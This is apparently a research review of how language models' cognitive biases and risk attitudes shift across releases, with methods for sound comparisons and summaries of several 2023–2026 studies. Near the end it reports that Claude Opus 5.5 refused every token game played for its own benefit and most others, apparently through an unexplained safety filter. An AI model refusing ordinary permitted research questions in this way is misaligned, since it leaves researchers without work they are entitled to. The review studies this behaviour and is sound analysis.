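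Providers also retire snapshots. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, the least biased model in Knipper and colleagues' benchmark. GPT-4.1, the second least biased, is due to shut down on 14 January 2027, along with GPT-4o. OpenAI gave three months' notice for these two, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months. A team that wants to try new questions on GPT-4.1 will probably have to do so before it shuts down, though OpenAI sometimes sells continued access.

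Anthropic has also formally retired Claude 3 Opus, but still offers it to paying subscribers of its chat site. A chat site is a poor substitute for the API, though. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o recommended outside help 40 times as often on OpenAI's site as through the API. Models with downloadable weights, such as Llama and Qwen, can still be tested after they are retired, since anyone can keep a copy.

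### Settings that differ between providers

A model often receives a system prompt, a set of instructions from the model's provider or an app's developer, before the user's message. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) describes asking GPT-5 for the date through the API and getting the correct answer. When he added his own system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the correct date in French. OpenAI had evidently supplied text that his prompt did not replace.

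The date alone would probably not change an anchoring score. But in Bose's tests, one sentence describing the model as sceptical eliminated conformity, so a hidden sentence about tone could change a bias score without the tester knowing.

Temperature also differs between studies. Malberg and colleagues used 0, while *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) used 0.5 for its main tests of 12 models. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) used 1.0. Knipper and colleagues used different temperatures within one study, running o4-mini at 1.0 but 24 other models only at 0.2.

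Suppose a model chooses between two options and gives the biased answer 30% of the time at a temperature of 1.0. At 0.2, it would give that answer about 1.4% of the time. If it gave the biased answer 70% of the time at 1.0, the share would rise to about 98.6% at 0.2. The higher temperature could therefore have made o4-mini look more biased or less biased, depending on the mix of questions. This arithmetic is only a rough guide for a reasoning model, because such a model writes many words before it chooses.

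Many companies let users set how much a reasoning model writes before answering. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave ten recent models moral dilemmas and varied the wording, labels and order of the answers. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 5 favoured particular words, labels and positions, but at maximum reasoning all of these effects were small. The same model would therefore have a different fingerprint at each setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, however, favoured the affirmative verdict at every reasoning level.

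Testing with reasoning on can also hide a change between versions. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) finetuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, a version trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved like one trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, the model's behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. Two releases could likewise score the same with reasoning on and differ with it off.

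Readers often can't tell which setting a study used or when it tested the model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Only 18.4% of all full-text papers in the audit gave the date of testing.

Tools such as web search also matter, because a model that can look up a fact needs an anchor less. The size of this effect is hard to isolate. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that a model without tools keeps about 69% of its performance on a coding benchmark, but the comparison behind that figure also switches from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o.

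### Answer formats and refusals

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one task, they asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told the models to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 did not write out steps as instructed, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four.

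Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model can behave differently without losing any ability. In the programming tasks, for example, Chen and colleagues checked only whether the whole reply would run as code. The June version of GPT-4 added other text around its code, so a reply could fail even if its code was correct.

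The number task had a different flaw. It originally contained only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tested both versions on 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, neither version could do the task.

Chen and colleagues' revised study includes 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls. This result may differ from Narayanan and Kapoor's because the two teams chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, but about 95% of the composites in the range have one. The March GPT-4 may have recognised easy cases, such as even numbers, and guessed "prime" for the rest.

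A bias test in which "yes" is always the biased answer has the same flaw, and reversing half the questions would expose it.

Refusals also vary between versions and companies. Chen and colleagues found GPT-4 less willing to answer sensitive questions and opinion surveys in June than in March. Vitali and Banaji had to change one prompt because GPT-4o refused to give a number, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed no changes. Refusals varied by provider on two of Huang's dilemmas, both about veterinary care, so Huang analysed those dilemmas separately.

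### Old questions and newer models

Later models may have trained on a benchmark's published questions, or on questions that leaked during testing. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 255 studies in which researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to ChatGPT within a year.

A falling bias score may therefore mean that newer models are less biased or that their training data included the test questions. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic bias tests, but those tests are also the most likely to be in a new model's training data.

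Fresh questions help to separate the two explanations, provided that both models answer them. Here are invented bias scores for an old model and its successor:

| | Published questions | Fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| New model | 0.12 | 0.34 |

The score falls by 0.28 on the published questions but by only 0.10 on the fresh ones. The other 0.18 is specific to the published questions, most likely because the new model is familiar with them. A tester who gave the fresh questions only to the new model would compare its score of 0.34 with the old model's 0.40 on the published questions and find a drop of 0.06. This understates the drop because the fresh questions provoke slightly more bias; the old model also scored higher on them.

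The questions need new scenarios. Refilling Knipper and colleagues' templates takes almost no effort, but a model that has learned the published scenarios may also recognise the refilled versions.

### Results that arrive late

*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. Among those from 2026 whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release. Faster peer review would not solve this, because for 80.6% of the journal articles published after a successor's release, the successor was already out when the journal received the manuscript.

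Research on cognitive biases has the same lag. Vitali and Banaji tested whether models condemn a person for using Bayes' rule to judge that a surgeon is more likely to be a man, even though the models reason the same way. Their September 2026 paper describes GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as frontier models. The GPT-4o snapshot was two years old by then, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as retired since February 2026, so other researchers could no longer repeat the Claude half of the study through Anthropic's API.

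Bini and colleagues began work in 2023 and chose the four model families prominent at the time. The newest models in their January 2026 draft date from the first half of 2024. One of their main models was Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had scheduled for retirement on 5 January 2026. *CogBias*, from April 2026, left reasoning models for future work.

An old result can still be a sound record of how a particular model behaved. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) argues that the problem arises when a paper words its conclusion as a claim about present systems. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested.

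### How to run a sound comparison

A tester can remove most of these problems by running the old and new models together:

1. Choose dated snapshots or downloaded weights, and record the date, the settings and every prompt. Save the full replies, so that someone can score them again after the old model has gone.
2. Run both models during the same days and through the same kind of connection, alternating between them. A change in the testing software will then affect both.
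3. Give both models the published questions and a set of fresh ones, and keep some of the fresh ones private for the next release.
4. Run each model once with equal settings and once with its provider's defaults. Equal settings give the fairer comparison of the models themselves, while the defaults are closer to what customers get. Test reasoning models with reasoning on and off if the provider allows it.
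5. Run the old model a second time on the same questions. Kaplan calls this a null test, because the true difference is zero and any difference that appears is noise.
6. Report refusals and unreadable replies separately for each model, and check a sample by hand to make sure the software has read the answers correctly.

The null test provides a baseline for the other differences by measuring how often a single version disagrees with itself. Kaplan reports that Chen and colleagues found this happened on 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions, depending on the model. Between March and June, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed on a task about counting "happy numbers", which are defined by repeatedly squaring and adding digits, and that change is clearly too large for noise to explain.

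Smaller changes need more careful interpretation. *The Moving Target* (2026) made 40 comparisons between neighbouring generations of open models on trustworthiness tests. Scores moved by an average of 8.0 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 expected from noise alone. The average stayed between 6.4 and 9.4 points under stricter scoring or after excluding results with many unreadable replies, so parsing doesn't seem to explain the shift. However, the noise estimate assumes that answers are independent, which isn't true for questions that share a template.

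Comparing the models question by question also reduces noise, because some questions provoke more bias than others in almost any model. Suppose scores on 30 questions have a standard deviation of 0.3 within each model, and the two models' scores correlate at 0.8. The standard error of the difference between their averages is:

error = √[(0.3² + 0.3² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3) / 30] = 0.035

If each model had answered a different set of 30 questions, the last term in the bracket would disappear and the error would be 0.077. Paraphrases don't add to the 30 in the formula, and Kaplan counted six paraphrases of a question as one unit.

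A finding of no change should be reported with the largest change that the data cannot rule out. If the measured difference is zero and its standard error is 0.035, the 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.07, so the result is still compatible with a real change of about 0.07 in either direction.

### Splitting the differences into parts

With several families and generations, a tester can estimate how much of the variation in scores belongs to each. Here are invented anchoring scores for two families, Birch and Cedar, each with an old and a new model that answered the same questions in two wordings:

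| Model | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Birch, old | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Birch, new | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Cedar, old | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Cedar, new | 0.36 | 0.22 |

The eight scores average 0.40. Birch averages 0.50 and Cedar 0.30, so each family is 0.10 from the overall average. Squaring that distance and counting it once for each score gives 8 × 0.10² = 0.08. The old models average 0.43 and the new ones 0.37, each 0.03 from the overall average. Wording A averages 0.46 and wording B 0.34, each 0.06 from the overall average. The total variation is the sum of the squared distances between each score and 0.40, which is 0.12. The residual is what remains of that total after subtracting the other three parts.

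| Source | Calculation | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 8 × 0.10² = 0.0800 | 67% |
| Generation | 8 × 0.03² = 0.0072 | 6% |
| Wording | 8 × 0.06² = 0.0288 | 24% |
| Residual | 0.1200 − 0.1160 = 0.0040 | 3% |

In this example, a model's family predicts its anchoring score much better than its generation does. Wording matters four times as much as generation, so a tester who gave wording A to the old models and wording B to the new ones would see the average score fall from 0.49 to 0.31, when the real fall is from 0.43 to 0.37.

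The residual can contain more than random noise. Birch's average fell by 0.10 between generations and Cedar's by 0.02, and a split into these four parts counts that difference as residual. Repeated runs of each model would show whether the difference exceeds random noise. If it does, the tester should report it as a separate part, because it means the families are changing in different ways.

The labels can also mislead. Two companies' "new" models may have been released a year apart, and a family's share will include the effect of its provider's hidden prompts and default settings unless the tester can equalise them. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, but OpenAI released it more than a year later, so the apparent effect of size could partly be an effect of generation. Because the 67% comes from only two families, it describes Birch and Cedar and is a very uncertain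 guide to families in general.

A large family share for one bias does not establish a fingerprint either, because Birch might score higher than Cedar on every bias. To test for a characteristic pattern, the tester should subtract each model's average over all biases from its scores, then repeat the split for each bias. Any remaining family share reflects differences in which biases are relatively strong or weak in each family.

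## What changes from one release to the next

Studies of successive models mostly find that biases change between releases, often by a lot, and not all in the same direction. None of the studies below follows a full bias vector through a long series of releases. Each covers one or a few kinds of question, and together they examine OpenAI's models far more than any other developer's.

### Early jumps in OpenAI's models

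Some puzzles have a quick, intuitive answer that is wrong. If a patch of algae doubles in size every day and covers a lake after 40 days, many people say it covered half the lake after 20 days, when the answer is 39. Such errors emerged in OpenAI's models and then largely disappeared in ChatGPT. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites this history as a warning that a change in training or design can abruptly alter a model's biases. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) reviews further evidence that GPT-4 was more accurate than its predecessors on classic problems and less prone to the error in the Linda problem.

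*A Warning for AI Biases at Work*, a research summary on the Wharton School's website, reports nearly the opposite for the Linda problem. The researchers ran six preregistered experiments on the June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 40,000 trials in all, at a temperature of 1. GPT-4 gave the biased answer to the Linda problem 98.7% of the time, compared with 8.5% for GPT-3.5. In an experiment on availability bias, the figures were 93.2% for GPT-4 and 19% for GPT-3.5.

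Each trial began by asking the model to play a research participant, which may have prompted it to give the typical human answer, and a more capable model may play the part better. A single question also can't establish how a model handles representativeness in general. GPT-3.5's 8.5% could reflect correct logic or a tendency to pick one option because of its wording or position.

The summary lists GPT-3.5 as biased in four of the six experiments and GPT-4 in all six, though GPT-4's bias was often smaller. These counts are a poor guide to the size of the biases, because 1,000 answers per condition are enough to detect very small effects. In the framing experiment, for example, GPT-4 chose the risky option only 3.43% of the time, so if each framing made up half the trials, the rates under the two framings differed by at most 6.86 percentage points on average. GPT-3.5 chose the risky option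 84.93% of the time, so the larger change between these releases was in how much risk the model took, which a framing score doesn't measure.

GPT-4 showed a reversed anchoring effect, and GPT-3.5 showed a reversed endowment effect (people usually want more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it). The researchers also tried a two-sentence instruction meant to reduce bias. It affected the two models differently in five of the six experiments, so a company that found a helpful instruction for GPT-3.5 would have had to retest it on GPT-4.

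### Beliefs and preferences moved in opposite directions

Bini and colleagues asked each of 12 models ten belief questions and six preference questions, 100 times per question. Belief questions have an answer that follows from probability or statistics, such as how much one can infer from a small sample. Preference questions are about choices, such as whether to take a gamble. The researchers classed each answer as rational, the typical human departure from rationality, or neither.

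On average across the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, newer models were more rational on belief questions and more like people on preference questions. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten belief questions correctly, and its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered all ten correctly. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six preference questions, and Claude 3 Opus did so on four.

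The improvement in beliefs had limits. In a separate task, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro looked at a chart of a fluctuating quantity and predicted its next values. They did well one step ahead, but five steps ahead they overestimated how long a high or low value would last, as people do. The older models couldn't read charts, so this task doesn't show whether the error grew or shrank.

One preference question shows what "rational" meant in this study. In the first version, someone receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, she receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. The final amounts are the same in both versions, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first version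 and gamble in the second.

Bini and colleagues counted an answer as rational only if the model took the sure option both times. But the gamble also has an expected value of $1,500, so a model that chose by expected value alone could pick either option each time and fall into any of the three categories.

Familiarity with the experiments might also explain the opposite trends, because the prompts kept the psychologists' original questions. A newer model that had learned this literature better could repeat the correct answer to a belief question and the majority's choice on a preference question without weighing risks any differently.

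One of the study's own results fits this explanation. Bini and colleagues gave the models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on risky choice and told them to avoid the mistakes it described. On the three questions tested, rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points and human-like answers rose by about 20. The researchers attribute this to information overload, and they suspect that training on human feedback made the models' preferences more human-like in the first place.

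### Loss aversion fell past neutral

Wang and colleagues gave a gambling game to four OpenAI models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Each model played 30 sessions of 90 choices, with instructions to win as many points as possible, and the researchers compared the results with those of 747 people. In a third of the choices, the player could accept a coin toss that would win or lose points, or decline and keep what she had. The researchers then estimated how heavily each player weighed losses. Their formula for the value of a coin toss is:

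value = 0.5 × gain^α − 0.5 × λ × loss^α

Here λ measures loss aversion. It is 1 for someone who weighs gains and losses equally and 2 for someone who weighs losses twice as heavily. The exponent α allows each additional point to matter less as the amount grows. The average λ fell from 2.72 for GPT-3.5 to 0.57 for GPT-4.1.

GPT-3.5 was too cautious to maximise points. With α set to 1, a player with its λ of 2.72 turns down a toss that wins 40 points or loses 20, because 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 2.72 × 20 = −7.2, even though the toss gains 10 points on average. GPT-4.1 was too bold. With the same α, a player with its λ of 0.57 accepts a toss that wins 40 points or loses 54, because 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 0.57 × 54 = 4.6, even though the toss loses 7 points on average.

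Wang and colleagues suggest that newer models rely more on a symmetric calculation of gains and losses, but such a calculation would give a λ of 1. They also point out that GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as a player who maximised expected value, who would gamble in 55% of the choices. But an overall rate can match the ideal when errors cancel out, and GPT-4.1 gambled more than people did on tosses that mixed gains with losses.

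The value 0.57 is uncertain because the fitting procedure limited λ to between 0.5 and 5, and the average is close to that lower limit. The direction of the change is more certain, because the models accepted a larger share of mixed tosses with every release.

The models didn't differ significantly in α, the formula's measure of risk aversion. Each release made more consistent choices than the last, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more consistent than people. Over the same releases, one of the biases shrank to about a fifth of its original size.

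### Order effects that shrank but stayed

The change looks smaller when models weigh evidence in a criminal case, a task that, unlike evaluating gambles, has no formula they can apply. Bessis and colleagues adapted six real Polish cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence. The model rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. The researchers varied which passage came first and whether the model also gave a rating halfway through. Neither should affect the final rating, because the evidence is the same.

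In the original human experiment, whose participants included judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, final ratings were higher when the incriminating passage came last. The May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o was also sensitive to the order, and the halfway rating affected its final answer, though not in the same pattern as in people. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, showed similar but weaker effects. Instructions that stressed legal expertise or careful deliberation didn't reliably remove these effects from either model.

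The study ran 720 trials for each model and style of prompt, with 30 for each combination of case, order and rating procedure. It covered only two models, 19 months apart, and left settings other than temperature at OpenAI's defaults. More reasoning might have weakened the effects further.

The scores that Knipper and colleagues published also show uneven change. Microsoft's phi-4 scored far higher than the earlier Phi-3.5-mini on resistance to framing (0.822 against 0.262). On confirmation bias the two were almost identical (0.989 and 0.991), and on interpretation bias phi-4 scored slightly lower (0.624 against 0.668). Since phi-4 is several times larger, its size may explain much of the gain on framing.

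The changes look smaller between releases of the same size. The preview version of Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored 0.845 on framing, and the final version scored 0.818. No score changed by much more than 0.1 between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. These differences may partly be noise.

### Newer models follow expected value more closely

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed evidence on recent models. It measures certainty equivalents, where a certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a player values as much as a gamble. For example, a coin toss that pays 20 tokens or nothing is worth 10 on average. If a model prefers a sure 8 tokens to the toss but prefers the toss to a sure 7, its certainty equivalent is about 7.5, and it is risk averse. A risk-neutral model, which cares only about the average payoff, has a certainty equivalent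 of about 10.

The researchers offered this toss to 15 OpenAI models from five generations, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in up to three sizes. Each model chose 50 times between the toss and each sure amount, which ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

The last figure is what exact calculation should produce in this test. A model that compares averages chooses the toss over a sure 9 tokens. If it takes the sure amount when the two tie at 10, it switches between 9 and 10, and the fitted curve puts the switch at about 9.5.

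The smaller models moved toward risk neutrality less steadily. The certainty equivalent of the smallest size fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4, which means it became more risk averse, and then rose again. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of neutrality. A tester who compared only the smallest GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 models would have seen little change and missed the drop in between.

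The newer models' answers were also more consistent. Older models' answers depended on whether the toss or the sure amount came first, whether the 11 choices appeared together or separately, and whether the model had to explain itself. These effects mostly shrank from one generation to the next. The researchers also gave 68 variants of the prompt to four leading 2026 models. The answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.6 hardly changed.

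Claude Opus 5 was the exception. Its certainty equivalent shifted by up to 1.46 tokens depending on whether the choices appeared together, and by 0.95 when the options changed places. These figures measure how far the answers spread, so Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models, although the paper's text calls it the most stable.

### When a story surrounds the gamble

Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families. They used 21 situations, including games played on behalf of a person or another AI and realistic decisions about medicine, farming or a pension fund. They first measured how each model handled bare gambles of various sizes. They counted a situation as shifting a model if the model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it treated as equal in value to the gamble, clearly differed from the one expected for a bare gamble of the same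 size and spread.

| Family | Situations that shifted the older model | Situations that shifted the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet (4 and 5) | 11 | at most 1 |
| GPT (4o and 5.6) | 10 | 1 |
| Gemini (2.5 Pro and 3.8 Flash) | 13 | 1 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and V4 Pro) | 5 | 1 |
| Llama, Kimi and GLM combined | 26 | about 40 |
| All seven families | 65 of 131 usable results | 43 of 141 usable results |

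The combined row is calculated by subtracting the paper's counts for the first four families from its totals. The overall fall comes entirely from those four families. In the other three, stories shifted the newer models' answers more often than the older models'.

Part of that increase comes from a change in the baseline. Llama 4 Maverick and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, are more cautious than their predecessors with gambles presented without a story. Adding a story tends to bring their choices back towards risk neutrality, and the method counts that as a shift. Llama 4's choices were close to risk neutral in nearly all the situations. The baseline hardly changed for Kimi, made by Moonshot AI.

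Several of the older models worked out which option paid more on average, but chose the other because of the story. Separate language models classified the explanations behind 13,538 choices of the option with the lower expected value. Most of the tested models had stated an expected value in at least 93% of these explanations, and the figure was rarely wrong, which suggests that arithmetic errors were not the main cause of these choices.

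Newer models more often explained their choices using only the numbers. Among choices that followed expected value, the share of explanations that ignored the story altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations may not reflect how a model chose, but the choices themselves changed in the same way.

Even the newest models don't always follow expected value. In a separate test, the researchers raised the average value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million while keeping its proportions the same. A test with only small sums would have missed the resulting change in both models. GPT-5.6 was neutral at $10, but at $10 million it accepted a sure amount of about $9.2 million, giving up about 8% of the gamble's average value. The share Claude Sonnet 5 gave up rose from about 10% to 24%.

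Neutrality is also a debatable standard. In the pension-fund story, one fund returns either 12% or 2% a year for ten years, with equal probability, and the other pays a fixed rate. The benchmark treats 7%, the average of the two possible rates, as the neutral point. But GPT-5.6 sometimes calculated the first fund's expected final value, which is 0.5 × 1.12¹⁰ + 0.5 × 1.02¹⁰ = 2.16 times the original sum. The fixed rate would have to be about 8% to match that. A model that maximised expected final wealth would therefore reject a sure 7.5%, and the benchmark would class it as risk seeking.

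Other models had reasons for accepting less than a gamble's average payoff. Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of 13 realistic stories. In one, an AI system could make a fixed number of every 100 decisions without human review, or gamble on a new framework that would allow either 80 or 10. Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 14, even though the gamble averaged 45. It explained that it did not value independence for its own sake and that human review would catch its errors. If extra independence has no value to the model, refusing to gamble for it isn't a mistake about risk.

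### Why the findings on preferences seem to conflict

Bini and colleagues found that newer models had more human-like preferences, while Mikaelson and colleagues found that most newer models were closer to a calculator. The findings differ partly because the newest models in the first study came out about two years before those in the second.

Loss aversion in the gambling game declined across the two periods. GPT-3.5 was more loss averse than people, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were about as loss averse as people, and GPT-4.1 was much less so. Comparing only GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, as Bini and colleagues did for OpenAI's family, makes preferences look as if they were becoming more human, while starting the comparison at GPT-4 makes them look as if they were becoming less human.

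The tasks differ too. Mikaelson and colleagues mostly used tosses with a plain numerical comparison. Wang and colleagues told the models to maximise points, which makes expected value the obvious rule. Bini and colleagues used famous problems without such an instruction. When they did tell models to answer as a rational investor, rational answers to the preference questions rose by only 4.3 percentage points. If newer models respond as weakly to instructions, the wording of the goal can't explain much of the difference.

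The studies also use different standards, so the same model could look rational in one and risk averse in the other. Bini and colleagues consider a model rational if it takes the sure $500 and then the sure loss of $500. Mikaelson and colleagues would call that model risk averse if it would also accept somewhat less than the average value of a gamble to avoid the risk.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning training explains these changes. Older OpenAI models were closer to neutral when Mikaelson and colleagues asked them to explain their choice before answering, so working through the numbers does help. But OpenAI's models also moved towards neutrality across generations with their built-in reasoning modes off. Training for reasoning may still have changed how these models answer without it. Giving Bini and colleagues' 16 questions to the 2026 models, with reasoning on and off, would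 separate the effects of task and era much better than comparing studies does.

### Have the families converged?

If every company's models get better at calculating, their profiles should become more alike. This seems to have happened for some families. In Bini and colleagues' study, Gemini models were 22.9 percentage points less likely than GPT models to answer a preference question rationally. But in Mikaelson and colleagues' tests of bare gambles, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved identically at every combination of size and spread for which the paper lists results.

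Other models still differ widely. The table below converts their results into dollars for one gamble, a coin toss that pays $400 or nothing and is worth $200 on average.

| Model | Sure amount it values equally |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $190 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $190 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $185 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $172 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $165 |
| Kimi K3 | $137 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $123 |
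| GLM-5.2 | $65 |

GLM-5.2 would give up two thirds of the average value to avoid this toss, and its predecessor was less cautious. Llama has also moved away from the leading group. In Bini and colleagues' study, Llama models were 25 percentage points less likely than GPT models to be rational in their beliefs, but their preferences were similar to GPT's. By 2026, Llama's preferences in bare gambles were clearly different. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison isn't a clean measure of change, but it doesn't support the idea of a lasting Llama fingerprint.

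A model's developer doesn't reliably predict its behavior either. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, both from Anthropic, value the coin toss similarly. In the realistic stories, though, Sonnet 5 behaved much like GPT-5.6, while nine of the 13 stories made Opus 5 more cautious. Models also differed in how they chose for other people. When the tokens would go to a person instead of the model, the certainty equivalent for the 20-token toss fell from 9.60 to 7.76 for Kimi K3 and from 9.10 to 7.98 for Opus 5, but stayed at 9.50 for GPT-5.6.

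These comparisons cover only attitudes to risk, mostly in even gambles, so models that respond alike here could still differ on anchoring or belief bias. The family comparison also uses just one older and one newer model per family, and it compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with a model from Google's lighter Flash line. Some of the apparent change between generations may therefore be a difference between product lines.

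### Does a steadier model keep its profile longer?

When a model answers consistently, testers can tell more reliably whether its successor differs. But consistent answers within one release don't mean the next will answer the same way. In all six Wharton experiments, GPT-4's answers varied less than GPT-3.5's, yet in the framing experiment GPT-4 almost always chose the option that GPT-3.5 usually rejected.

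Mikaelson and colleagues think the newer models are steadier because they settle on a single rule, whether or not that rule is to maximise expected value. This suggests that a profile might last when a model settles on one rule. In some of the researchers' stories, a bad outcome had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. Models that treated this as an absolute limit gave nearly the same answers however the prompt was reworded, shifting by 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the story didn't make clear which rule applied, answers shifted by 0.15 to 0.24.

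If this explanation is right, a profile should last as long as successive releases apply the same rule to the same situations. OpenAI's recent full-size models fit this pattern, since the certainty equivalent rose by only 0.20 tokens between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, compared with 1.72 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. If a developer's next model applies a different rule, many answers could change at once.

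A profile that lasts because models follow expected value is also a poor fingerprint, since other companies' models follow it too. As models converge, they can become harder to tell apart even if each one becomes more predictable. Suppose the true differences between models on some bias have a standard deviation of 0.10 and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.05. The reliability of the scores is then 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.05²) = 0.80. If the standard deviation of the true differences shrinks to 0.02 and steadier answers cut that of the error to 0.02, reliability falls to 0.50.

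Opus 5 had one of the most distinctive profiles in Mikaelson and colleagues' study, so its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, would have been a good test of whether such a profile lasts. But the researchers left Opus 5.5 out of the main analysis because it refused so many of the questions. Opus 5 had refused none of 17,750 prompts, while Opus 5.5 refused every token game played for its own benefit and 69% of those played for a person with no money at stake.

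The refusals seem to depend more on wording than on the decision itself. Opus 5.5 refused the story about independent decisions 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. A safety filter produced the refusals without a stated reason, so the researchers couldn't find out what had triggered it or whether the model behind it still weighed risks as Opus 5 had.

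## Whether fingerprints come from pretraining, finetuning or chance

A developer can make a new release by finetuning its existing pretrained model again or by pretraining a new one. Fingerprints that come from pretraining should survive new finetuning, while those that come from finetuning should survive a new pretrained model if the developer keeps its finetuning data and methods. Chance may matter as well. A training run depends on random details such as the order of the examples, so a developer could repeat the same data and methods and still get a different fingerprint.

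### Biases that appeared after finetuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) compared pretrained models with finetuned versions from the same families. It tested them for belief bias, the decoy effect (adding a clearly inferior option changes the choice between the other two) and the certainty effect (a particular preference for sure outcomes).

In one certainty test, the control prompt offers a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000. The treatment prompt offers an 80% chance of $4,000 or a sure $3,000. Both probabilities are four times higher in the treatment prompt, so anyone who weighs outcomes by their probabilities should make the same choice both times, however cautious they are. People tend to switch to the sure $3,000 in the treatment prompt. The score is the share of treatment answers that choose the $3,000 option minus the share of control answers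 that do.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, pretrained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5, finetuned | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, pretrained | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5, finetuned | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, finetuned | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every score in the table is higher after finetuning. An OpenAI model with only instruction tuning scored 0.24 on the certainty effect, so reinforcement learning from human feedback may have added to the bias. However, the two OpenAI models could differ in other ways.

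A pretrained model can also score near zero for bias because it isn't doing the task. On the decoy questions, GPT-3 almost always chose the last option, whatever the options were. On belief bias, believable content can mislead a model only if the model responds to the content of an argument. Up to GPT-3.5, OpenAI's models became both more accurate and more biased on this test.

One result for Mistral suggests that a tendency can exist before finetuning and stay hidden. When researchers added a few examples of the answer format, with unrelated choices such as a white or a black shirt, the pretrained model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the finetuned version's 0.29. Similar examples left the other pretrained models' scores low. *Instructed to Bias* left open whether the biases came from pretraining, finetuning or both.

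### Swapping the finetuning data

Itzhak and colleagues studied that question in 2025, reusing Malberg and colleagues' benchmark. They used two pretrained models whose training data and recipes are public, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's developers had finetuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants. T5's developers had finetuned it on Flan, a set of more than 1,000 language tasks in question-and-answer format.

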